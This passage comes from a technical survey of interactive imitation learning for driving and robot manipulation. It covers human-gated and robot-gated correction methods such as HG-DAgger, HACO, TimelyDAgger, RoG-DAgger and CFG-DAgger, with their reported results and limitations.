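Doubt measures disagreement among the networks, so it can stay low when networks trained on the same data make the same mistake. For example, if the expert sometimes steers around a second parked car that the novice can't detect, every network learns the same wrong compromise between steering around it and not.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* illustrates both kinds of error with two runs in a driving simulator. In one, the car ahead turned suddenly and the expert stepped in, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold. In the other, disagreement was high enough to trigger a request for help on a bend that the improved policy could handle.

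Disagreement can also be harmless. Menda and colleagues, who introduced doubt, assumed that the expert has mainly one right action in each state. Many current policies can represent several right actions and pick one, so two good policies may disagree in a familiar state. In *Diff-DAgger*, Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) tested this with ensembles of five policies on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. When all the demonstrations turned the block the same way, disagreement flagged every failing run, but also 89% of the successful ones. When half the demonstrations turned it the other way, disagreement flagged only 29% of failures. They suggest that the policies now disagreed strongly even on the training data, which raised the threshold and hid real problems. When the robot had to plug in a charger, disagreement caught 22% of failures, compared with 68% for their own method, which checks how well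 a single policy's planned actions fit what it learned in training.

A familiar state can be risky too. A robot may have seen a ring above a peg hundreds of times and still drop the ring. The gate in ThriftyDAgger, from Hoque and colleagues, therefore also uses an estimated chance of success. Without that estimate, the novice succeeded in 49 of 100 tests instead of 73. But the full gate also collected more than five times as many human actions per successful training run, which may explain much of the difference.

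Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* that ensembles can be overconfident when conditions change after training. Their robot keeps a range of plausible actions around its own choice and asks for help when the range is wide. The range widens when the expert's action falls outside it and narrows when it falls inside. When the expert changed strategy, for example by wiping in zigzags instead of a straight line, this robot asked for more help than one that relied on ensemble disagreement.

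### How a late takeover could raise τ

The log records the policy's doubt when the expert takes control, which happens after the expert first sees a problem. The error has usually grown during this reaction delay, though this is reasoning rather than a tested result.

Suppose doubt is 0.30 when the car is 40 centimetres off centre and 0.50 at 60 centimetres. The expert wants to step in at 40 centimetres, but the car is drifting at 0.8 metres per second and the expert takes a quarter of a second to act, so the logged doubt is 0.50. If most late-round takeovers are like this, τ would be near 0.50 and the estimated permitted set would extend to 60 centimetres, further than the expert considers safe. The error would grow if the expert came to trust the policy more over time, since τ depends on the final takeovers, when an expert is most likely to be relaxed. An expert who steps in too early would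 cause the opposite error.

A team can reduce the problem by logging doubt at every step and checking its value a second or so before each takeover. The full log would also show how high doubt rises when the expert sees no need to take over. HG-DAgger does not use those readings to set τ, so τ does not indicate how often it would raise a false alarm.

### From predicting danger to switching control

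Kelly and colleagues proposed that, after training, a car could hand control to a more cautious controller when doubt exceeds τ, but they left this to future work. Later researchers have developed the broader idea that takeovers can teach a robot when to ask for help, mostly using measures other than doubt.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, treat the moments just before each takeover as examples of failure. This uses the period that τ misses and provides examples without letting the robot crash. A person watches the whole first round, as in HG-DAgger. The software then learns to recognize similar moments and simulates 200 possible ten-step continuations so that it can request help early. After three rounds, the robot and human together packed real coffee pods successfully 92.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% with Hoque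 and colleagues' gate requesting help.

The alarms still matched human judgment only loosely. Across four tasks, 21% to 32% of the time steps flagged by either the software or a supervising person were flagged by both. That was better than the 4% to 20% for the alternatives, but only one person supervised each task. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a later version that relaxes the alarm threshold for tasks in which people need to intervene less.

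The driving study that illustrated the ensemble's errors also trained its gate on corrections. A network gives high scores to actions that differ clearly from the expert's, and the car requests help when its action scores in roughly the top 5%. With 2,000 steps of expert attention, the resulting policy completed 82% of test drives, versus 61% for HG-DAgger. Those steps included the time HG-DAgger's expert spent only watching, so HG-DAgger collected about 900 expert actions and the new method about 1,900. The expert was a trained network, which doesn't get tired, so the study can't show how much effort the gate would save a person.

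#### One threshold or two

If τ alone determined when to switch control, control could change hands at almost every step while doubt hovered around 0.30, which is what HG-DAgger was meant to prevent. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses separate thresholds for taking control from the policy and for giving it back. It compares the current camera images and the policy's planned actions with recordings of successful runs, and switches only after two consecutive checks agree. It recalculates the thresholds after each round of training.

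In ten runs where a box was moved during the task, AutoIntervene made ten correct calls for help and no unnecessary ones. An earlier method that uses one threshold for both directions called for help at the right time in eight runs but also made about 42 unnecessary calls.

Tang and Zhi also compared automatic switching with letting the operator decide when to switch, on seven real tasks for a two-armed robot. After two rounds, average success was 80.0% with automatic switching and 68.6% with manual switching, though manual switching did slightly better on two of the tasks. The operator controlled the robot for an average of 123 seconds per task with automatic switching and 180 with manual. Tang and Zhi suggest that people keep control after the problem is over, which fills the data with things the policy can already do. The comparison is some of the best evidence against human gating. However,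 AutoIntervene takes its thresholds from successful demonstrations, so it doesn't test whether takeovers can set them.

### TimelyDAgger

TimelyDAgger (Zhao et al., September 2026) starts with a threshold from successful runs, then adjusts it based on what the expert does after taking over. It works with VLA policies, in which a vision-language model passes a long list of numbers, called features, to the part that generates actions.

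1. **Learn what normal looks like.** The software collects features from successful demonstrations and finds the main directions in which they vary, using principal component analysis. If there were only three features and the demonstrations all lay close to a tabletop, the analysis would find the tabletop.
2. **Score each new state.** The score is the distance between the current features and that normal region, or in the example the height above or below the table.
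3. **Set a first threshold.** The software finds the highest score in each of a separate set of successful runs and puts the threshold, γ, near the top of those values.
4. **Call the expert.** When the score exceeds γ, the expert takes over and finishes the task.
5. **Judge the timing.** If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the call probably came too late. If the expert does nearly what the policy would have done anyway, it probably came too early.
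6. **Adjust the threshold** for the next run:

γ_new = γ · exp(−βy)

Here y is 1 for a late call, −1 for an early one and 0 if the call is not clearly either, and β sets the size of the change. If γ is 10 and β is 0.1, a late call lowers the threshold to 9.05 and an early one raises it to 11.05.

Step 5 addresses the weakness of τ described above. A late takeover can raise τ, but it lowers γ, because the software adjusts γ based on the correction itself rather than the score when the correction began. But the signs of a late takeover are only rough, since an expert may back away from an object because the task requires it. And because γ applies to the whole task, a takeover judged late at one stage makes the robot ask for help sooner at every stage.

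Zhao and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 11 tasks with up to three VLA policies per task, for 15 task-policy combinations. They changed the position, orientation or type of the objects so that the original policy often failed. They then retrained the policy with the same number of expert actions for each method. The table averages the published success rates.

| Source of the training data | Average success | Combinations in which it did best |
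|---|---|---|
| TimelyDAgger | 70% | 13 |
| Diff-DAgger | 52% | 1 |
| Complete demonstrations | 49% | 0 |
| Rule standing in for a human gate | 47% | 1 |

The gains are large, but they don't show that TimelyDAgger chooses better moments than a person, because the experiments used a rule in place of the human gate. It is also unclear how much the threshold adjustment contributes, because Zhao and colleagues compared versions with and without it on only two tasks, though it helped on both.

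Detecting failures accurately did not guarantee useful training data. In one of the two combinations where TimelyDAgger performed worse, its score separated failing runs from successful ones perfectly, but the retrained policy succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 76% for the rule.

The test with a real robot did include human takeovers. The robot had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board that the researchers had moved to one of two new positions. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate at both positions. The human supervisors tended to step in after the plug was misaligned, so they used part of each correction to realign it. Zhao and colleagues report selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials for each method and don't explain how they selected them, so the size of TimelyDAgger's advantage is uncertain.

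## Human takeovers in driving research since 2019

After Kelly and colleagues tried HG-DAgger on a car in 2018, driving researchers looked for ways to learn more from each takeover. In the first studies, a person took control of a simulated car or a small physical one. Some later studies replaced the person with a program, so they are not human-gated. The newest work uses human takeovers again, this time by drivers of cars already on the road.

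### A person takes over a small or simulated car

#### Expert Intervention Learning

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). EIL is human-gated and gives the expert the same job as HG-DAgger, but it also learns from the novice's own driving. An expert who leaves the novice in control implicitly accepts its driving, while one who takes over signals that the last few moments were bad.

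EIL learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the car always picks the cheapest action. Training tries to satisfy three constraints, where B is a fixed threshold:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the novice's actions while the expert was content to watch
- Q(s, a) > B for the novice's last few actions before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) during a takeover, where a is the expert's action and a′ is any other

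The user decides how many steps before a takeover count as bad. The start of the takeover can also count as bad, because the car is still in trouble then.

EIL with only the third constraint is HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues prove that a novice trained this way can copy the expert's recoveries nearly as well as the best available policy. But they also give a counterexample in which the novice does arbitrarily badly at avoiding situations that need a takeover, because its training doesn't reward avoiding them. These results partly answer whether HG-DAgger has a guarantee like DAgger's. With all three constraints, EIL's guarantee covers both recovering from these situations and avoiding them.

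The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car from an open-source racing platform, but the task was to avoid collisions, not to race. The car chose among 64 paths, each about 3 metres long. The last 15 steps before a takeover counted as bad. In simulation, with a scripted expert, EIL beat HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavioral cloning. On the real car, a human expert taught each novice to take a sharp right turn.

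| Method | Expert samples until reliably collision-free | All samples until reliably collision-free | Jerkiness after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as much driving as EIL, but its final policy weaved. Its jerkiness, a measure of how much the steering angle keeps changing, was almost twice the human's. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries.

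A conference reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' paper thought the comparison might be unfair because HG-DAgger had used fewer samples. The published jerkiness scores partly answer this objection because they come from policies with 24 rounds each. Another reviewer suggested that the expert had never tried to demonstrate smooth driving, so HG-DAgger had little chance to learn it. The test is also small and covers a single corner, so it is best read as an early sign that the discarded steps are useful.

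In *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) added a test in a car-racing video game. The expert was a trained network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states, so its takeovers were inconsistent. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but both then stopped improving. EIL uses the timing of takeovers as a training signal, which doesn't help much when the timing is erratic.

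#### HACO: learning what a takeover is worth

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) present HACO, another human-gated method, in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. A person sits at a steering wheel in the MetaDrive driving simulator and presses a paddle to take over.

HACO estimates how good each action is for the rest of the drive, rather than only copying the expert's actions. This estimate is called a proxy value because there is no real reward. During a takeover, training raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action the novice proposed. Training also passes values backwards in time, so an action that leads to valuable states becomes valuable itself. HACO can therefore also learn from the novice's own driving.

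When the researchers trained on these values alone, the novice drove straight for the edge of the road. The human then had to take over, and the novice had learned that human driving was valuable. HACO therefore also charges the novice for causing a takeover:

cost = 1 − cos(a_N, a_H)

Here a_N is the novice's action and a_H is the human's, each a vector with steering and acceleration components. The cost is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. It applies only to the first step of a takeover.

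With a fixed cost of 1 per takeover, the trained car never moved. Li and colleagues explain that people often take over late, when the novice may already be correcting its mistake, so a fixed cost can penalize the right action. The cosine cost avoids this but ignores the size of the action, so it is 0 when the novice brakes gently and the human brakes hard.

On 50 unseen road layouts, HACO's novice reached its destination 83% of the time. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the human drove for 8,316 of those steps. HG-DAgger succeeded 4% of the time after 50,000 steps.

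That 4% exaggerates HG-DAgger's weakness. It comes from a single training run, and the training data included a large set of ordinary demonstrations that probably outweighed the corrections. Intervention Weighted Regression, which gives corrections more weight, reached 64% in the same test. Much of HACO's apparent advantage over HG-DAgger may therefore come from how each method balances its data rather than from learning values.

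HACO's trained novice also drove slowly and often gave way at intersections when it didn't need to, because its human teachers had usually slowed the car down to rescue it.

#### Learning from states the car never reached

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), developed by some of the same researchers, also uses learned values to make takeovers rarer. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) extends PVP from simulation to real mobile robots. Its method, PVP4Real, trains the robots from human takeovers as they happen, without a reward or pretraining.

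Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) introduced PPL, a human-gated method, in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. It changes both what the human sees and what the novice learns. The screen shows where the car will go in the next second if it repeats its current action, so the person can take over before anything goes wrong, much as with PHIL's headset.

When the human takes over early, the recordings contain few of the dangerous states that the novice may later reach by itself. PPL fills this gap with predicted states.

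1. When the human takes over, the software predicts the next ten states the car would have reached if the novice had kept repeating its action.
2. For each of the first four predicted states, it records that the human's action is better than the novice's.
3. Training makes the preferred action more likely than the rejected one, and also imitates the human's driving as HG-DAgger does.

Suppose the novice is heading straight for a parked car and the human steers 10 degrees to the left. PPL also records "10 degrees left, not straight on" for the next four predicted states. By the fourth, 0.4 seconds later, the car may need to turn more sharply, so the label is only roughly right. In tests, success peaked with four predicted states and fell when PPL predicted much further ahead.

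After 10,000 training steps with a human expert, which took 12 minutes, PPL succeeded in 76% of test drives. PVP reached 46%, Intervention Weighted Regression 23%, HACO 11% and EIL 1%. HACO trained for a third as many steps as in its own study, which may explain much of its low score. EIL's result suggests that its success with a small car and 64 fixed paths doesn't carry over to busy traffic.

Cai and colleagues didn't include HG-DAgger, but they tested a similar variant of PPL that kept the preview and imitated the human's driving without using the preferences. With a trained network as the expert, this variant succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 81% for full PPL. The driving tests all used MetaDrive, which members of the same group developed, and PPL has yet to control a real vehicle.

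The same three researchers also built the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), a robot-gated alternative intended to free the expert from the constant watching that PPL makes easier but still requires. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, this learned gate outperformed HG-DAgger for the same amount of expert attention. It triggers fewer requests for help as the novice improves, and the researchers report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

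### A program takes over

In a simulator, a program can read the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so it can drive well without interpreting camera images. Researchers call such a program a privileged expert. The next two methods use one in the simulator CARLA. Both are described in terms of human takeovers, but a program decides when to take over and then does the driving, so neither is human-gated.

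#### TakeAD

In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn from takeovers on real roads but had no public data, so they ran a rule-based planner alongside the novice in CARLA. The planner takes over for exactly two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the novice's by more than a threshold.

In each round, the novice first imitates the planner's takeovers together with the original demonstrations, then learns to prefer the planner's action to its own most likely one.

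The researchers tested TakeAD on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. A route counts as a success if the car finishes on time without violations. The driving score, out of 100, gives credit for partly completed routes and subtracts points for violations.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| One round, imitation only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
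| One round, preferences only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| One round, both | 65.85 | 34.88% |
| Several rounds, both | 71.39 | 40.83% |

Improvement stopped after the fourth round, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the original policy's design. For example, the policy could detect traffic lights but not tell whether they were red.

#### RoG-DAgger

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, acknowledge the value of human judgment but consider human gating too costly to scale. Their automated expert decides when to take over by simulating what would happen next.

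Suppose the novice is driving at 10 metres per second towards a stopped truck, and the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs about 8.3 metres to stop. At 12 metres from the truck, the novice keeps control because braking would still work. At 7 metres, the car can no longer stop in time, so the expert checks whether it could steer around the truck. The expert takes over if it finds a safe path, and brakes as hard as it can if it finds none and a crash is imminent. The novice therefore gets into difficult situations, but the expert usually steps in while a correction is still possible.

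In a separate run, the researchers let the novice make mistakes such as crashing or running a red light. The expert then works out what path and speed in the moments before the mistake could have prevented it. A human supervisor could not safely allow such crashes on a real road.

RoG-DAgger also addresses the problem of an expert that sees more than the novice. When planning, the expert ignores vehicles outside the novice's field of view. If an unseen vehicle causes a crash, the software discards the examples from before the crash, because the novice couldn't have known what to avoid.

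This method improved SimLingo, an existing driving policy that combines images and language. Its driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 85.07 to 90.11 and its success rate from 67.27% to 73.29%. On Longest6 v2, which has routes about ten times as long, the driving score rose from 22 to 45. On Fail2Drive, which tests driving in unfamiliar situations, the success rate rose from 55% to 63%.

TakeAD's final scores on Bench2Drive are much lower, but it started from a weaker policy, so the gap doesn't show which training method is better. TakeVLA labels the moments before a takeover with warnings such as "decelerate" and adds reinforcement learning. It did about as well as RoG-DAgger (89.72 and 73.73%).

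Takeover timing seems to matter a lot. Leaving out the run with simulation-based takeovers lowered success on Bench2Drive by 7.7 points. Removing the examples from before takeovers lowered it by 5.6 points, and letting the expert use unseen vehicles lowered it by 2.9.

The expert with the restricted view had a success rate of 81.81%, compared with 92.27% for the planner it was based on. Yet the novice it taught did better than one taught by a similar method with the stronger planner. The two methods also differed in when the expert took over, and using the restricted expert in the other method did not improve that method's results. An expert's own driving score is therefore a poor guide to how useful its corrections will be.

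### Drivers take over production cars

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) uses takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers or safety testers supervised the cars and took over when they thought it necessary, so the data are human-gated. But unlike an HG-DAgger expert, they were not there to teach the policy, which was trained later from the logs.

The car saves the 30 seconds of driving before and after each takeover. Filtering left 11,162 of these one-minute segments, or about 186 hours of driving. Most of the takeovers involved navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) or avoiding obstacles (22.3%).

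The policy receives laser scans and images from seven cameras. Ten times a second, it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and follows the start of the one it rates highest.

#### Moving corrections earlier

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver starts braking two seconds later. The six-second path recorded from the moment the pedestrian appears contains two seconds without braking and four seconds of braking. A policy that imitates this path learns to brake two seconds too late.

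Ren and colleagues correct for this by starting the recorded path at a later point and moving it back to the car's current position:

τⱼ(k) = p(0.1k + Δⱼ) − p(Δⱼ), for k = 1 to 60

Here p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, and Δⱼ is how much earlier the correction starts. The five shifts are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. With a shift of 1.5 seconds, the car in the example starts braking after half a second. The log continues well past the takeover, so the software can fill in the end of the path with recorded driving.

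An earlier correction isn't always better. At 10 metres per second, a turn made 1.5 seconds earlier starts 15 metres too soon and may cut across a kerb. In two of the researchers' four illustrated cases, some shifted paths left the drivable area. The researchers drop a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees, but these limits are loose and don't account for kerbs.

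Drivers also sometimes take over when the policy's plan was fine, so the software adds the policy's 32 original paths and three random variations of each. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, this makes 134 candidates for each moment.

#### Choosing a better target

A second network scores the candidates in light of the surrounding scene. It learns in two ways.

In ordinary driving and after takeovers, the network learns to give the highest score to the candidate path closest to the one the car took. In the six seconds before a takeover, this objective has only a tenth of its usual weight, and the network instead learns to score the recorded path below a typical alternative. A takeover is evidence that something in the recorded path was wrong, but it doesn't identify which alternative was right, so the network has to learn that from the rest of its training.

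The software then replaces the recorded path with the best candidate as the training target, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if the candidate scores at least 0.1 higher. If the recorded path scores 0.80, for example, the candidate must score at least 0.90. In a sample of the training data, this replaced about a third of the targets before takeovers. Finally, the researchers retrain the parts of the driving policy that propose and select paths. The scoring network is not needed in the car.

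#### Results in reconstructed scenes

The researchers tested the policy in simulation, using three-dimensional scenes reconstructed from logs of takeovers held out of training. These reconstructions provide realistic images as the policy takes a new path. A drive succeeds if it passes automated checks, including those for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs.

| Situation | Scenes | Before | Direct imitation | Improved targets |
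|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Imitating the logs directly reduced the number of failures from 171 to 145, and the full method reduced it to 108. Because both policies learned from the same takeovers, the difference suggests that a company can get considerably more from its logs by repairing the corrections before training on them.

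The size of the gain, however, depends heavily on the settings. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.93%, hardly better than direct imitation. Adding shifts of 2.0 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%, though on a slightly different set of valid scenes. Using five random variations per path instead of three lowered it to 78.62%. Ren and colleagues tested all these settings on the same benchmark as the final method. If they also used that benchmark to choose the settings, the headline result is probably somewhat too high.

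The other traffic in the reconstructions follows its recorded path whatever the policy does. The vehicle behind won't slow down if the policy brakes earlier than the original car did, and an oncoming driver won't give way. This could make the policy look worse or better than it would be on a real road. The automated checks the researchers list also don't include whether the car followed its route, although navigation caused the most takeovers.

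### From steering commands to planned paths

The newest driving systems learn to plan a path several seconds long, instead of choosing the next steering angle as in the original HG-DAgger experiments. Work on production cars now uses stored logs instead of live training sessions.

| Method | Who takes over | Human-gated? | What the policy chooses | When it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (2018) | Person | Yes | Steering angle and speed | After each round |
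| EIL (2020) | Person | Yes | One of 64 short paths | After each round |
| HACO (2022) and PPL (2025) | Person | Yes | Steering and acceleration | During the session |
| TakeAD (2025) | Program | No | Path, plus steering and pedals | After each round |
| RoG-DAgger (2026) | Program | No | Path and speed | After collecting takeovers in a simulator |
| Improving While Deployed (2026) | Driver or safety tester | Yes | Six-second path | Later, from logs |

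HG-DAgger's distinction between the novice's steps and the expert's is harder to apply when a policy outputs planned paths. If a policy outputs a single steering command, each recorded command comes from one or the other, and the software can discard the novice's. But a six-second path that begins two seconds before a takeover contains both the mistake and its correction. Discarding the whole path loses the correction, but a policy that imitates it learns to correct late. Researchers now have to decide what the car should have done in those two seconds, which HG-DAgger did not require.

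Logs provide far more takeovers than a live session, and nobody has to spend time training the car. But the drivers don't know what the policy needs to learn, and the log doesn't record why they took over. Feedback is also slower, because the company has to send out the new policy and wait for drivers to take over again. Ren and colleagues report only one such update, so whether a second would bring a similar gain is unknown.

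## Correcting vision-language-action policies

Most new work on robot arms starts from a large pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) policy instead of an untrained network. These policies still make mistakes that their training data don't cover, so a person has to watch the robot and correct it.

### What pretraining leaves out

A VLA policy usually learns from thousands of hours of recordings from many robots, then from a few hundred demonstrations of the task it will do. Nearly all of these recordings show someone succeeding, so few include problems such as a sleeve slipping out of the gripper halfway through a fold. As a result, a large policy can drift into unfamiliar states just as a small driving network can. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes as unfamiliar objects, unexpected physical behaviour and the quirks of a particular robot.

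The results of pretraining and demonstrations are hard to predict. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the same pretrained policy separately for each task, using 200 to 900 demonstrations. Without corrections, the fine-tuned policies plugged in a phone charger 90% of the time, aligned a cloth with a frame 37% of the time and never hung a snack packet on a rack.

### What changes from HG-DAgger's small networks

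Kelly and colleagues' novice policy turned seven numbers into a steering angle and a speed. *Meituan-Robotics-0* describes a policy that takes three camera images, the robot's pose and a written instruction, and produces 50 future actions of 20 numbers each. This difference affects every step of HG-DAgger.

**Retraining a VLA policy takes a lot of compute** because it has billions of weights. Zhao and colleagues ran most of their methods on a single gaming graphics card but needed a data-centre processor for DAgger, which retrains the policy itself. Teams therefore tend to collect more corrections before each round of training.

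Many VLA policies generate actions by flow matching. The policy starts with a chunk of random numbers, called noise, and changes it in about ten small steps into a chunk of actions, with the network computing the direction of each step. Different noise can produce different actions from the same observation. Corrections also have to fit the length of a chunk, which causes the windowing problems described earlier.

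Because one network follows many instructions, each correction has to be stored with the instruction the robot was following, and training on corrections for towels also changes the weights used to fold shirts. The policy also may not follow the wording closely. When Meituan's policy had to align blocks in a simulated test, it sometimes grasped the box instead, a more familiar action. Corrections that all have the same instruction wouldn't fix this, because the network can fit them without using the instruction's wording.

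**Fine-tuning can erase other skills.** Murray and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA policy on 50 demonstrations of a simulated hammering task. Success at hammering rose from 40% to 80%, but average success on five other tasks fell from 96% to 2%. This loss matters less if the robot will only do one job.

### Folding clothes with DeMaVLA

*DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a 6.6-billion-parameter policy from the appliance maker Midea that uses two arms to fold shirts, skirts, trousers and towels. The paper bases its correction procedure on HG-DAgger.

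1. Pretrain the policy on about 5,000 hours of recordings of two-armed robots.
2. Fine-tune it on demonstrations of all four kinds of folding.
3. Run the policy on the real robot while an operator watches. The operator takes over when the state is unsafe, unstable or clearly worse than it should be.
4. Give the operator sole control until the cloth is back in a state from which the policy can continue. Record the images, instruction, robot pose and human actions during the takeover only.
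5. Add these recordings to the earlier data and continue training with the same flow-matching objective. Repeat for further rounds, then train the final policy on the data from all of them.

The main change is to the trigger in step 3. A badly aligned towel is not dangerous, so an operator who intervened only when there was danger would rarely correct the folding.

The folding data total 37 hours, with 21.9 for shirts, 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for trousers and 3.0 for towels. Su and colleagues collected corrections in that order and found that later garments needed less data, which they attribute to skills carried over from earlier ones. Towels may also be easier to fold than shirts.

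In each test, the robot had five minutes to take a crumpled item from a basket, spread it out and fold it. The table compares results over 20 trials per garment for DeMaVLA and π0, an older VLA policy that Su and colleagues fine-tuned for folding.

| Garment | π0 | DeMaVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 90% | 95% |
| Skirt | 95% | 100% |
| Trousers | 65% | 75% |
| Towel | 55% | 100% |
| Average | 76.3% | 92.5% |

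DeMaVLA succeeded in 13 more trials than π0, nine of them with towels. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of the corrections, because the two policies also differ in design and pretraining. Pretraining alone made a large difference. When Su and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining and kept the shirt-folding data the same, success rose from 55% after 500 hours to 70% after 2,500 and 100% after 5,000. DeMaVLA shows that HG-DAgger's procedure fits into a modern training pipeline, but not how much the procedure contributes.

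### Before and after corrections at Meituan

Meituan's report compares policies before and after corrections. Meituan first trained its policy on 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, then on demonstrations and corrections for three real tasks.

| Task | Requirement for success | Demonstrations | Episodes with corrections | Training windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter blocks | Spell "MEITUAN" with seven blocks, all the right way round | 500 | 200 | About 900,000 |
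| Garment folding | Finish within 120 seconds | 400 | 400 | About 1.1 million |
| Ethernet cable | Pick up the cable, pass it to the other arm and plug it in fully | 200 | 450 | About 300,000 |

The team tested each policy without help in 30 trials per task. Trained on demonstrations alone, neither Meituan's policy nor π0.5, a newer version of π0, succeeded at folding in any trial. Some of these failures may have been slow folds, since the time limit meant that a garment folded in 150 seconds counted as a failure. Corrections with HG-DAgger substantially improved both policies and brought them to similar success rates on this task.

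The team also added corrections in equal batches and trained a new policy after each one. Performance on the letter-block and folding tasks improved quickly and then levelled off, while performance on the Ethernet task was still improving after the last batch. The Ethernet task had the fewest demonstrations and requires the most precision, so the policy probably had more left to learn. Tracking improvement by batch helps a team decide how to divide the operator's time between tasks.

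In this test, the policies with more corrections also had more data overall, so it can't show that 400 corrections are better than 400 extra demonstrations. The evidence for that comes from smaller studies with equal numbers of each, such as those by Yan and colleagues and Moletta and colleagues.

#### Rollback: redoing the mistake

An ordinary takeover teaches the policy how to recover from a mistake, such as a jammed Ethernet connector, but not how to avoid it. Meituan's Rollback lets the operator pause the robot, choose an earlier moment from the log and move the robot back to it using the recorded actions. The operator then does that part of the task correctly. The software keeps both the robot's failed attempt and the operator's replacement. Rewinding the robot doesn't undo some changes to the scene, such as a dropped cable. If the operator can't restore the earlier scene, they make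 an ordinary correction instead.

#### CFG-DAgger: learning from the replaced actions

CFG-DAgger trains on both the robot's attempt and the human's replacement for it, whereas HG-DAgger would discard the attempt. It gives the policy an extra input, which is "positive" for demonstrations and human replacements and "negative" for the replaced attempts. CFG stands for classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation.

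When the robot runs, the policy predicts two action chunks from the same observation and the same noise, a₊ with the positive label and a₋ with the negative one. The robot executes

a = a₋ + 1.25 · (a₊ − a₋)

Suppose the positive prediction moves the connector 2 millimetres right and the negative one moves it 2 millimetres left. The formula gives −2 + 1.25 × 4 = 3 millimetres right, which is further from the mistake than the positive prediction alone. If the two predictions agree, the formula leaves the prediction unchanged, which is useful because a replaced attempt often contains good movements before the error. PHIL, which improved a pretrained VLA policy in tests described earlier, also learns from rejected actions.

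Meituan compared CFG-DAgger with HG-DAgger and with RECAP, a reinforcement-learning method explained below. All three started from the same pretrained policy and used the same 200 demonstrations and 450 Rollback episodes of the Ethernet task. In every round, the team ran each method's policy for a third of the episodes to avoid favouring one.

CFG-DAgger did better than both alternatives after every round. At the end it succeeded in 21 of 30 trials (70%), compared with 18 (60%) for RECAP, a difference that could easily be chance. The progress scores, which give a third of a point each for grasping the cable, passing it over and inserting it, are more informative. They averaged 0.90 for CFG-DAgger and 0.67 for RECAP. CFG-DAgger therefore completed 81 stages. Its 21 successes account for 63, which leaves 18 for the nine failures, or two each, so it reached the insertion stage in every trial.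 RECAP's 12 failures included only six completed stages in total, so most of them happened before insertion. CFG-DAgger seems to have made the first two stages much more reliable, although the comparison covers only one task and one training run per method.

### Imitating the takeovers

The simplest way to use a takeover is to imitate it, as HG-DAgger does. The main choice is then how much weight to give it. DexHiL, the robot-hand system from Han and colleagues, gives corrections half of the total training weight, much as Intervention Weighted Regression does. DexHiL also discards the part of each episode before the last takeover, because it often contains conflicting movements.

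Han and colleagues started with 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks and added ten recordings per task in each of three rounds. They compared weighted corrections, unweighted corrections and ordinary demonstrations. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials.

| Additional data | Pulling out a tissue: start | Round 3 | Picking up a plush toy: start | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2 | 15 | 0 | 7 |
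| Unweighted corrections | 2 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted corrections | 2 | 19 | 0 | 13 |

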